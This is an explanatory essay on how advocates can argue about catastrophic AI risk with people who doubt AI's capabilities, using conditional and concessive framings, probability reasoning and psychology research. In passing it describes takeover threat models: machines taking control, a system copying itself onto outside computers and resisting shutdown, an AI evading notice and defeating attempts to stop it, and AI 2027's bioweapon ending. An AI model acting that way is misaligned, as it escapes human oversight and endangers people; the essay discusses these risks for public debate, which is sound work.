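# Conditional and Concessive Arguments about AI Risk for People Who Doubt AI's Capabilities

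## What are conditional and concessive framings, and whom are they for?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control over society, either because people misuse AI systems or because the systems act against the wishes of those who run them. Some researchers and advocates count it among the most urgent problems of the century. Many other people dismiss it, often because they think AI is overhyped. To them, software that invents citations or makes mistakes in spreadsheets seems unlikely to threaten civilisation. A capability skeptic is someone who doubts that AI is, or will soon become, capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

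Advocates can use conditional and concessive framings to seek a capability skeptic's support for safety measures without first winning the argument about capability. In a conditional framing, the advocate argues that a risk follows if AI reaches some capability, without asserting that it will. In a concessive framing, the advocate grants a skeptic's point about AI's limits and then argues that the risk still matters. A categorical framing does require winning the capability argument, because the advocate states, without condition or concession, that dangerous AI is coming. The advocate can also pause the argument and ask what evidence would change the skeptic's mind.

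### One message in four versions

Here is a short message about AI risk in its categorical form:

> Within ten years, AI companies will build systems that outperform human experts at nearly everything. Nobody knows how to control such systems, and losing control of them could kill millions of people. Governments should require companies to pass independent safety tests before going further.

The message consists of a dated forecast, a claim about the state of safety research and a claim about what would happen if control failed, followed by a demand. It covers only the case in which the forecast is right, so a reader who thinks the forecast is silly has no reason to go on to the second sentence.

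The conditional version changes little except the opening:

> If AI companies build systems that outperform human experts at nearly everything, nobody will know how to control them, and losing control could kill millions of people. Governments should make companies pass independent safety tests before they go further.

Logicians call the "if" part of such a sentence the antecedent and the "then" part the consequent. The speaker asserts only the link between the two and leaves open whether or when the antecedent will come true. A skeptic can agree with the first sentence without giving up any opinion about AI.

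The demand at the end, though, has no "if" in it, so getting from the link to the demand requires some view of how likely the antecedent is. That likelihood is part of a speaker's unconditional estimate, which is their overall probability of catastrophe. Suppose two people agree that expert-beating systems would bring a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, but one thinks such systems have a 90 percent chance of arriving within ten years and the other thinks 5 percent. Leaving aside other routes to disaster, the first person's unconditional estimate is 18 percent and the second's is 1 percent. They may still disagree about what governments should do, even though they accept the same conditional sentence.

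A concessive version might run:

> Today's AI systems still fail at much of the work people give them, and they may go on failing for years. But companies are spending heavily to fix those failures, and nobody knows how to control a system that no longer has them. Losing control of one could kill millions of people. Governments should make companies pass independent safety tests before they go further.

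The speaker commits to more here than in the conditional version. "Still fail at much of the work" is a factual claim about present systems, and it can go out of date. The speaker leaves open how long the failures will last. The argument itself follows "even so", and an advocate can make either of two points there. One is that the limit may not last, as in this example, which is a conditional argument with an implicit "if". The other is that the harm does not require the missing capability at all, which is a stronger claim and needs its own evidence.

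The last version is a question:

> You doubt that AI will become capable enough to be dangerous. What would a system have to do, and by what date, for you to agree that companies should have to pass independent safety tests?

Asking a skeptic what an AI system would have to do before they worried more requires almost no claims about AI. It does assume that the skeptic's doubt rests on something observable, which is not true of every doubt. A good answer identifies a crux, a question whose answer would noticeably change someone's view of the matter in dispute. It is also fair to ask the advocate what an AI system would have to keep failing at, and for how long, before the advocate worried less. If both people write down their answers, they have a pre-registered milestone, which is a capability test specified in advance with a date, a way of judging it and, ideally, what each side would conclude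 from it. Writing this down makes it easy to spot moving the goalposts (replacing a test with a harder one after a system has passed it).

Speakers mix these forms freely. The concession often comes first, to earn a hearing, and the conditional follows.

### What a skeptic has to account for in December 2026

How plausible any doubt about AI is depends on when someone voices it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated these measurements on November 20 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a human about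 a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, although most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Those results are for work that a computer can check. The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the evaluation designs of Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

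### Four kinds of capability skeptic

In late 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into those who think AI is real and dangerous and those who think it is fake and useless. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, objected that this oversimplified a varied movement, and listed eight wings, with a separate entry for the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who fits several. Only one wing, which Riley called neo-Luddite, came close to thinking AI is fake. Riley grouped people mostly by profession and politics. Someone choosing an argument would find it more useful to group them by which step in the case for AI risk they reject, which gives four main kinds.

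#### Today's systems are unreliable, or do not understand

Some skeptics think current AI systems match patterns well but reason badly. Riley placed several cognitive scientists in this group, along with linguists who hold that reproducing the surface of language does not prove that a system understands it.

Good evidence still supports the complaint about reliability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included the two strongest models on Epoch's index. The writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. Naam calculated that, at an 80 percent success rate, the estimates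 are 33 times the task length OpenAI sees in practice and 41 times the length Google sees. As Faisal relayed the figures, the length in practice is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. The same models can have an 80 percent success rate on messy office tasks that take minutes and a 50 percent success rate on checkable tasks that take a week.

Conceding that AI is unreliable suits this skeptic best, since they can see its failures for themselves. Whether any argument for risk remains after this concession depends on the harm in question. Someone using AI to look for a way into a computer network can run it a hundred times and needs only one attempt to work, so a high failure rate hardly matters. But unreliability is a real obstacle to an AI system acting alone for months undetected, so an advocate who concedes it gives up a good part of the case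 for that scenario.

A conditional does less well, particularly with those who say that machines do not understand. If they believe that expertise requires understanding and that no such machine can have it, they will think the condition "if AI companies build systems that outperform human experts" can never be met. It helps to describe what the system does, without mentioning understanding. When asked what evidence would persuade them, skeptics about reliability can name a task and a success rate, but skeptics about understanding may be unable to name any behaviour that would count, and it is worth finding that out early.

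#### Progress will stall

Other skeptics may be impressed by present systems but expect them to stop improving before they become dangerous. Many of the scientists on Riley's list thought that training language models with more data and computing power would not produce general intelligence, though a good number were hopeful about other methods.

The conditional fits this person most naturally. They dispute the antecedent but often not the consequent, so the conditional helps the two sides find out how much they already agree on. It cannot change how likely they think the antecedent is, and if they put that likelihood close to zero, they can accept the whole argument and still see no reason to act. Conceding that today's systems have faults also achieves little, because they already count those faults as evidence that progress will stall. A concession about the future, that progress may well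 slow down, is more relevant to their doubts.

Asking for evidence is more productive here than with any other kind of skeptic, because a stall would show up in measurements that both sides can read. So far those measurements count against the view that a stall has begun. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are therefore a more reliable guide to the speed of improvement, which is what would change in a stall, than to the level reached.

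METR also studied Anthropic from the inside in November 2026. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic had parts of the study redacted. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, but all of them are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, which makes them easy to train on, and Epoch AI cautioned that other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way. A skeptic can therefore still predict a stall on work that nobody can check automatically, but it is now much harder to argue that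 progress in general has already stalled.

#### Capability will grow, but its effects will come slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known holders of a view that only loosely fits the label "capability skeptic". Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, separates AI methods from the applications that companies build on them and from the adoption of those applications. It argues that each moves at its own pace, so large economic and social effects would take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people and organisations to stay in control throughout, and called superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They doubt AI's power in the world but accept that its test scores are rising. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani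 and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, while human and organisational change sets the pace for society. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years.

The argument "if capabilities keep improving, then catastrophe" fails to persuade someone who expects AI to keep improving but thinks institutions will adopt it slowly. This person accepts the premise but doubts that catastrophe follows from it, so more evidence of AI progress doesn't help. The advocate has to explain how the harm would come about and show that it does not depend on adoption by slow-moving institutions. Hospitals and banks adopt new tools slowly because they have regulators, habits and something to lose. A criminal group has fewer of these constraints, so misuse is an easier case to make here than a gradual handover of the economy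 to machines.

The relevant concession to this skeptic is that institutions slow things down, not that AI makes mistakes. Asking for evidence can work if the question is about something like how fast firms hand over consequential decisions, rather than benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor invited such questions by trying to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. They may still disagree about what to do. They want society to become more resilient to many kinds of AI harm, and they argued that drastic measures based on fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. They could grant that the sample message describes a real danger and still object to its last sentence, depending on how drastic the tests were.

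#### Talk of danger is marketing

The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru object to how the whole subject is framed. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traced the term to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth and argued that it was a marketing term even then, covering unrelated problems. On this view, the term still groups chess programs, protein models and chatbots as if they were one advancing technology. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna warned in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that whoever is behind a headline about revolutionary AI "is selling you a bill of goods" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website).

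Warnings of catastrophe fall under the same suspicion. Duran (2026) introduced an interview with Gebru, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the apocalyptic storyline is "a massive marketing scheme" for gaining resources and power. In September 2026 the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review carried an essay by Gebru and Bender, *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (roughly, "Is superintelligence near? Don't be fooled by AI companies' hype"). They argued that the summer's AI hacking incidents came down to poor security, and that talk of a "runaway" model shifts blame from the company to the product. They also argued that AI's recent mathematical results were less new than they looked. That last claim is about capability and can be settled by evidence, but the point about blame would stand however capable the models were.

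For that reason, none of the three moves reaches this skeptic easily. A conditional about systems that outperform every expert sounds to them like the same advertising with an "if" added. A concession does a little better, because sellers seldom dwell on their product's faults, but it doesn't address who profits. Asking which test result would change their mind misreads the objection, which doesn't depend on what AI can do, at least as Green (2026) put it in *Deconstructing AI Hype*. Green argued that hype does its damage by concentrating power and resources in the AI industry, whether or not it describes the technology accurately, and that the right response is to contest that power.

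They may have a different one. An advocate could ask what would show that a warning was not serving the industry, and a plausible answer is support for rules that cost the industry money. The sample message ends by demanding independent tests that companies must pass. Someone who wants companies to answer for their products might back that demand while rejecting the rest of the message. Whether it is fair to call the warnings marketing is a separate question that bears on when these framings sound evasive.

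People rarely hold only one of these positions. Kapoor and colleagues expect slow effects and also see a "growing chasm" between what AI does on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, which is close to the complaint about reliability. Riley lists Bender among critics who take the power of AI companies very seriously, and Bender has also disputed what the systems can do. An advocate who guesses wrong may make a concession about error rates to someone who never cared about them, so there is a case for asking the question about evidence before choosing what to concede or what to put after the "if".

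## Is "if capabilities keep improving, then..." a sound argument?

Alan Turing gave an early conditional argument about machines taking control in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme from Manchester. He spent most of the talk arguing that people could build machines that closely imitate a human mind. Near the end, he asked listeners to assume this "for the sake of argument" and consider the consequences. He predicted that intellectuals would resist such machines for fear of losing their jobs, but that they would probably be mistaken, because trying to keep up with the machines would give them plenty to do. The machines would soon outstrip human abilities, he argued, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

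Even a listener who found the idea of thinking machines absurd could follow this reasoning. But a sound argument needs true premises as well as valid reasoning, and "if thinking machines arrive, they will take control" is only one premise. The case for worrying also needs a premise about how likely the machines are to arrive.

### What accepting the conditional changes

Probability theory has a formula for combining the two:

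P(harm) = P(C) × P(harm | C) + P(not C) × P(harm | not C)

C stands for some capability appearing by some date, and P(C) is the probability that it does. P(harm | C) is the probability of a catastrophe if the capability arrives. The rest of the formula is the probability of a catastrophe if it doesn't arrive, weighted by how likely that is. The total, P(harm), is a person's unconditional estimate. The formula holds whatever anyone thinks about AI, so people can disagree only about the numbers that go into it. A conditional framing is an argument about one of those numbers, P(harm | C).

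Suppose for now that there is no risk without C. The table compares a skeptic, a worried person and a much firmer skeptic, and shows what happens when the skeptics accept parts of the worried person's view.

| Person | P(C) | P(harm given C) | P(harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Skeptic | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Skeptic who accepts the worried person's view of what follows from C | 10% | 20% | 2% |
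| Skeptic who accepts the worried person's view of capability | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Firm skeptic | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Firm skeptic who accepts the worried person's view of what follows from C | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |

The worried person's estimate is 32 times the skeptic's because they differ eightfold about capability and fourfold about what would follow from it. A conditional argument that succeeds completely removes the fourfold difference and leaves the eightfold one. That is progress, but in this example, resolving the disagreement about capability, which the advocate chose to avoid, would have reduced the gap more.

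The conditional has almost no effect on the firm skeptic. Their estimate rises from one in 20,000 to one in 5,000, and few people would change their vote over that. Better arguments about the consequences would not help much either. Even if the firm skeptic became certain that C would bring catastrophe, their estimate could not rise above one in 1,000, because the risk that comes through C cannot exceed the probability they assign to C.

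A small probability can still justify some effort. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.005 percent chance of killing everyone means 400,000 expected deaths. Some advocates of reducing existential risk rely heavily on such calculations. *Epistemics*, on the blog Reflective Altruism, calls this move "the nontrivial probability gambit" and quotes several examples. In one, a blogger assigns a 0.01 percent chance to an estimate that the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> happy people, and infers that lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>20</sup> would create 10<sup>28</sup> extra lives.

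This replaces the conditional argument with a different one, about whether tiny chances of enormous losses should guide policy. The same reasoning would apply to any catastrophe that nobody can rule out, so a skeptic can reject it without being wrong about AI. It also depends on the least reliable number in the calculation. Few people could say whether their P(C) is 0.1 percent or 0.001 percent, and the lower figure reduces the expected deaths from 400,000 to 4,000. A better reason to act on a modest P(C) is that safeguards may take longer to develop than the warning period allows.

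Agreeing with a conditional can also concede less than it seems to. In elementary logic, an "if... then" statement counts as true whenever the "if" part is false. The firm skeptic, who is at least 99.9 percent sure that C won't happen, should then be at least that sure that "if C, then catastrophe" is true. Yet they put the chance of harm at only 5 percent if C does arrive. People rarely use "if" in the logician's sense, but someone who says "sure, if that ever happened" may mean only that they don't expect it to happen. It is safer to ask the skeptic to imagine that C has arrived and then say how likely harm would be.

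The example has so far ignored harm without C, which matters more the firmer the skeptic is. With P(C) at 0.1 percent, nearly all the probability lies in futures without C. If those futures carry a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, they add about 1 percentage point to the total risk, 200 times what C adds for the firm skeptic. What counts as a future without C depends on how the advocate defined C. If C means systems that outperform human experts at nearly everything, the conditional doesn't cover a criminal group that designs a pathogen with the help of a much more limited system. An advocate who can show that such a harm is likely should make that case directly, and doesn't need to change the skeptic's view of C.

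### Vague conditions, missing dates and gaps in the reasoning

All this assumes that both people mean the same thing by C. "If capabilities keep improving" is easy to accept because even small improvements make it true. A model that scores two points higher on next year's programming test satisfies it, and the growth in METR's time horizons already satisfies it many times over. But the consequent, that AI could kill millions of people, depends on a much stronger condition, such as systems that act for months without supervision. The listener agrees to the weak condition, and the speaker then draws conclusions from the strong one. Even the speaker may not notice the switch, because the wording stays the same.

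Naming a specific capability fixes the vagueness of "if capabilities keep improving". A skeptic can put a probability on "if an AI system can copy itself onto outside computers and keep running for a month while its developer tries to shut it down", although the wording is clumsy. They may also say that they would find such a system alarming, which they wouldn't say about "improving capabilities". An if-then commitment needs the same precision, because a company can always deny that a vague condition has been met.

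A missing date weakens the argument in a similar way. Turing's "at some stage" could mean 1970 or 2500. Suppose a skeptic thinks C has a 1 percent chance of arriving in any year in which it has not yet arrived. Their P(C) is about 10 percent over ten years and about 63 percent over a century. If the argument gives no date, an advocate can quote the larger number to show how much the skeptic has conceded and then ask for laws suited to the next decade. The passage of time also can't count against an undated conditional, because C may always be about to arrive.

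Even when the antecedent is precise, the consequent may not follow from it. In his talk, Turing gives a reason to expect machines to become cleverer, which is that they don't die and can talk to each other. He doesn't explain why a cleverer machine would seek control, or how it would take control from the people who own the building and the power supply. The sample message about expert-beating systems fills this gap with the claim that "nobody will know how to control them". That may be right, but it is a forecast about safety research and needs its own evidence. Safety researchers will keep working while capabilities improve, and a system that frightens people may lead to more funding for their work and stricter rules.

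Suppose catastrophe requires a system to have harmful goals, escape notice, gain access to something dangerous and defeat attempts to stop it. If each step has a 70 percent chance given the ones before, the chance of all four is 24 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 66 percent. Each step sounds likely on its own in both cases, so a fluent story from C to disaster is a poor guide to P(harm | C). The calculation can also understate the risk if there are several separate routes to disaster and the skeptic has counted only one.

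### When the "then" swallows the "if"

Even a precise, well-supported conditional can be misused. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described how this happens in *If and Then* (2007), a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology. Ethicists were debating immortality, mind-reading machines and enhanced human beings, none of which existed. Nordmann noticed that their sentences tended to start with a possible technology and end with a problem that needed attention now, treating the possibility as a fact along the way, so that "an imagined future overwhelms the present". He called this foreshortening the conditional.

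The clearest example concerns ageing. Nordmann accepted as "true and perfectly legitimate" the statement that, if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the cure amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who now doubts that research can deliver immortality is already complicit in murder. This turns a question for people who have the cure into an accusation against people who don't, without addressing whether the cure is possible.

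Trends can have the same effect. Nordmann quoted draft minutes from a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Their speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020, "assuming a similar rate of progress". Nordmann objected that "if present trends continue" served as a virtual assurance that they would.

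The phrase was also ambiguous, because the same two measurements can be extended in different ways. At 150 five-letter words a minute, and the eight bits per letter that Nordmann's figures imply, natural speech needs about 6,000 bits a minute. The devices would reach that rate around 2013 if they kept multiplying their speed by 20 every four years, but not until after 2600 if they kept adding 38 bits a minute every four years. Anyone who says "if AI progress continues" should also specify which quantity is growing and along what kind of curve.

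One argument Nordmann criticized was about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI made a big assumption that could turn out false, so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann took this as an inference from "we can't be sure it won't happen" to "it is as likely as not", and compared it to creationists' demands that biologists prove evolution beyond doubt. That reading seems unfair, because Bostrom concluded that people should consider the possibility, and a modest P(C) is enough to justify that. But Nordmann was right that a lack of proof on either side does not settle what P(C) is.

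Nordmann did not reject every argument about the future. He accepted the one about global warming because people had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow or stop it. He also thought some extrapolations were reasonable, and that one could recognise them by whether they provide the basis for research that someone is currently funding. AI does far better on these tests in 2026 than it did in 2007, because METR and others have measured a trend and AI companies are spending heavily with the stated aim of building much more capable systems. It doesn't pass completely, because Nordmann also credited the case for global warming with not assuming entirely new capabilities, and most arguments for losing control of AI do assume them.

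In 2008, the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann's claim that ethical concern is a scarce resource and that ethicists were squandering it on incredible futures. She answered that a rule against discussing unlikely scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and exclude some of ethics' most important projects. Roache argued that people should direct their concern to whatever is most valuable, and that a sufficiently severe outcome can deserve preparation even when it is very unlikely. A low P(C) in the formula therefore isn't enough to dismiss the argument.

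That answers the complaint about wasted attention well, but not the complaint about foreshortening. Weighing a severe outcome against its probability works only if the probability is accurate, and Nordmann charged that these conditionals make remote futures look closer than they are. Roache mentioned this charge in a note and set it aside, on the grounds that it did not by itself make a compelling case against speculation. That is true of speculation in general, but for someone assessing a particular conditional about AI, foreshortening matters more than wasted attention.

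Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, offered a compromise in 2010 and developed it in a later book chapter. Grunwald agreed that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, provided that speculators make clear what kind of knowledge each claim rests on. Even then, the result never counts as applied ethics, and Grunwald preferred to call it explorative philosophy. The demand for clarity is the best reply to Nordmann because it keeps the conditional argument, while a speaker who writes down P(C) and the grounds for it can't so easily go on to treat the "if" as settled.

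The other proviso seems too strict, at least if it means that speculative reasoning can never support advice about what to do. Every safety rule for a new technology depends on some guess about how people will use it. The sample message ends by asking governments to require independent tests, and that advice should be judged by how good the guesses are and how much the tests would cost.

Philosophers have continued to disagree. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, sided largely with Nordmann, and argued that unrealistic scenarios are hard to justify in applied ethics and do harm if they draw attention from more urgent issues. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which looks mainly at computing, defends speculation because it lets people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. Turing's 1951 talk supports that defence. The prospect of machines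 outstripping people was remote then and gave no one a reason to pass a law that year, but it was still worth asking what would happen if they did.

### What imagining an outcome does to its probability

Nordmann drew his evidence for foreshortening from texts, but psychologists had already found something similar in people. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In another small experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined their university's football team having a good or a bad season. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict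 a better win-loss record. Asking students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it made no further difference.

Later work made the effect look more general. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed studies of this kind and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler proposed that they temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. While they do so, they search for and interpret evidence differently and neglect the alternatives. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true, such as assuming it for the sake of argument, is enough to raise their confidence in it.

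If Koehler was right, a conditional framing can raise a listener's P(C) without giving them any evidence about C. An advocate might welcome that, but it would be the error Nordmann described, and a skeptic who notices it has good reason to trust the advocate less.

Estimates of P(harm | C) can also be too high. In *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) studied how people judge the likelihood of an outcome given a condition, using word associations because the correct answers were available. Thirty students saw pairs of words and estimated what percentage of people, on hearing one, would reply with the other. Every student overestimated, and the average estimate was 49.6 percent, compared with a true average of 9.4 percent. The error was no smaller when the link between the words was weak. Students overestimated by 58 points for pairs where only about 4 percent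 of people gave the reply, slightly more than for pairs where 24 percent did.

Koriat and colleagues attributed this partly to the way an outcome draws attention to whatever in the condition fits it. Someone who hears "superhuman AI" and "catastrophe" together may think of speed, copying and secrecy. If asked instead about superhuman AI and lasting prosperity, the same person might have thought of cheap medicine and given that outcome a high probability too. Guessing word associations is very different from forecasting how machines will behave, so we shouldn't correct an AI estimate by the same factor. But the direction of the error is still a reason for caution about any P(harm | C) estimated by considering only one outcome.

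The reasons given for a probability estimate can change how people react to it. Flugstad and Windschitl had people read a doctor's probability estimate for a hypothetical operation and the doctor's reasons for it. Those who read positive reasons were more optimistic than those who read negative reasons, although the estimate was the same. An advocate who says "5 percent" and then describes the disaster in detail may therefore leave a listener more worried than 5 percent warrants.

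Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, linked the direction of the effect to how easily people can picture the event. Carroll's students could easily picture an election victory. A skeptic who tries to imagine software seizing control of a country but can't get past the first step may end up more skeptical than before. That would be no better as reasoning, because how hard an event is to imagine is weak evidence about whether it will happen. A skeptic who often pictures the AI industry collapsing should likewise expect to overestimate the chance that progress will stall.

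Explaining a second possibility can reduce this bias in some cases. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, gave students the records of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and asked some of them to explain why a taste for risk might go with success, or with failure. Students rated the relationship between risk-taking and success on a 13-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. Those who explained success averaged 10.1, those who explained failure averaged 5.9, and a comparison group that explained nothing averaged 8.2. Groups that explained one relationship and then a different one stayed close to the comparison group, averaging between 8.2 and 8.9, even when the second relationship was not the opposite of the first. This remedy may not work for every conditional question, because Koriat and colleagues found that their students' overestimates largely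 persisted despite attempts to make them consider other outcomes.

In a conversation about AI, this suggests asking the skeptic for P(C) before making the conditional argument, and having both people explain at least one way C could happen without a catastrophe. If the skeptic's P(C) is higher at the end and nobody has offered evidence about capability, the argument has probably persuaded them for a bad reason.

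## What can be granted to a skeptic, and how have advocates done it?

An honest concessive argument must grant a real limit on AI's capabilities and still work once that limit is granted. Advocates differ widely in how much they grant, and the two campaign guides discussed below grant almost nothing about capability.

### An essay, two guides and two replies to critics

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio answered thirteen objections, several from people who thought human-level AI was impossible or far away. He agreed that the chatbots of the day did not reason or plan as well as people and often behaved inconsistently. He also accepted that closing the gap might take new breakthroughs and that progress could stall for decades. He even granted that AI lacks "true" intelligence, if that means being intelligent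 the way humans are.

He argued that none of this settled whether AI was dangerous, because the risk depends on what a system can achieve, not on how it does so. He objected to people talking as though capabilities would stay at their current level forever. He also argued that anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence, because nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, and laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place.

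The conditional comes near the end, where Bengio asks what would happen if people built a superintelligent AI and it had goals dangerous to humanity. To readers who compare his argument to Pascal's wager, he cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction-level harm. For readers who trust AI researchers' guesses, this means the argument doesn't rest on a tiny probability. He also makes the condition easier to meet by arguing that AI would not need every human ability to become dangerous, because a system that matched the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies and quickly build something stronger.

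Bengio's concession about reasoning and planning is now badly out of date, but this barely weakens the essay, because he was describing "current" systems and allowed that the gap might close.

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* is a short guide for people who want to raise the subject with others. It recommends plain language, no hyperbole and admitting that nobody in the field has all the answers. These are concessions about the advocate's knowledge. On capability, the guide's core message is an unconditional forecast, credited to "many experts", that far smarter AI is coming soon. It comes closest to answering a capability skeptic when it suggests starting with harms that have already happened, such as deepfake frauds that fooled executives, and then taking the "small step" of noting that future systems will be far more capable. A skeptic who expects progress to stall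 disputes that step. Deepfake fraud also shows only that criminals can misuse AI, not that people could lose control of it.

The campaign group ControlAI's *Handling Common Reactions* covers three reactions: that the risk sounds like science fiction, that the world has more immediate problems, and that worrying about it is anti-progress. ControlAI advises supporters to acknowledge the first concern, but then lists AI's current abilities and famous predictions that failed. One is the astronomer Simon Newcomb's claim in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, that no practical machine could carry people long distances through the air. Every example is of a technology that did arrive. A list of technologies that experts promised and nobody delivered would support the opposite conclusion, so the examples show only that it is risky to call a technology impossible.

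ControlAI suggests the wording "once we have AI systems that can match human intelligence", with "once" where a conditional would have "if". It supports this forecast by quoting the heads of AI companies, who are among the worst authorities to cite to someone who thinks talk of danger is marketing. Neither guide has an entry for the person who says AI is overhyped.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) deliberately conceded almost nothing. He argued that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the last, and that at some point the series will pass human level. He granted that improvement will eventually level off, but saw no reason to expect it to do so just below human level. The letter is persuasive largely because of Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker, a psychologist, doubted that larger models would get past failures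 such as being unable to add one trophy to two. Later models did this easily, and by October 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Such a record is fair evidence of how far to trust someone's next claim about AI's limits, but it didn't end the argument. Pinker (2026) replied at length the next month in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, using Alexander's taunt "Really? Really?" as his first heading and distinguishing AI safety from AI doom. However, a quarrel between two public opponents is a poor test of what would persuade anyone else.

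The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but concedes more than the other advocates discussed here. His argument rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A reader who uses AI at work every day objected that he saw no sign of this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agreed that current systems are worse than people at almost everything and lack basic learning abilities. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems, he said, but it can't be his video editor. He then argued that progress in AI research is unusually easy to measure, so AI could become very good at that job and use it to remove the other limits.

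This concession is the best constructed of the group, because the reader can keep believing everything they have seen at work and still have an argument to answer. It also narrows the dispute to whether AI research is that easy to measure. Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that defining a measure nobody can game is most of the work, and some evidence now supports her objection.

### What two opposing camps granted each other

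The most careful exchange of concessions so far grew out of a public dispute. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month, and readers saw the two as opposites.

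Neither side conceded much at first. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a rebuttal by the AI 2027 team, disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. It granted that some institutions would resist AI for as long as they could, and that the need for robots and refitted factories would slow its use in industry. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained why a middle ground was hard to find, but credited Kokotajlo with one real concession, made on a podcast. He accepted that his 2021 forecasts about AI's effects on society had not even pointed in the right direction, although his forecasts about the technology had been eerily accurate. This is an excellent example for an advocate to use with someone who expects slow effects.

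Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They looked for near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted a statement of what the camps agreed on, and five writers from the two camps revised it with him until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

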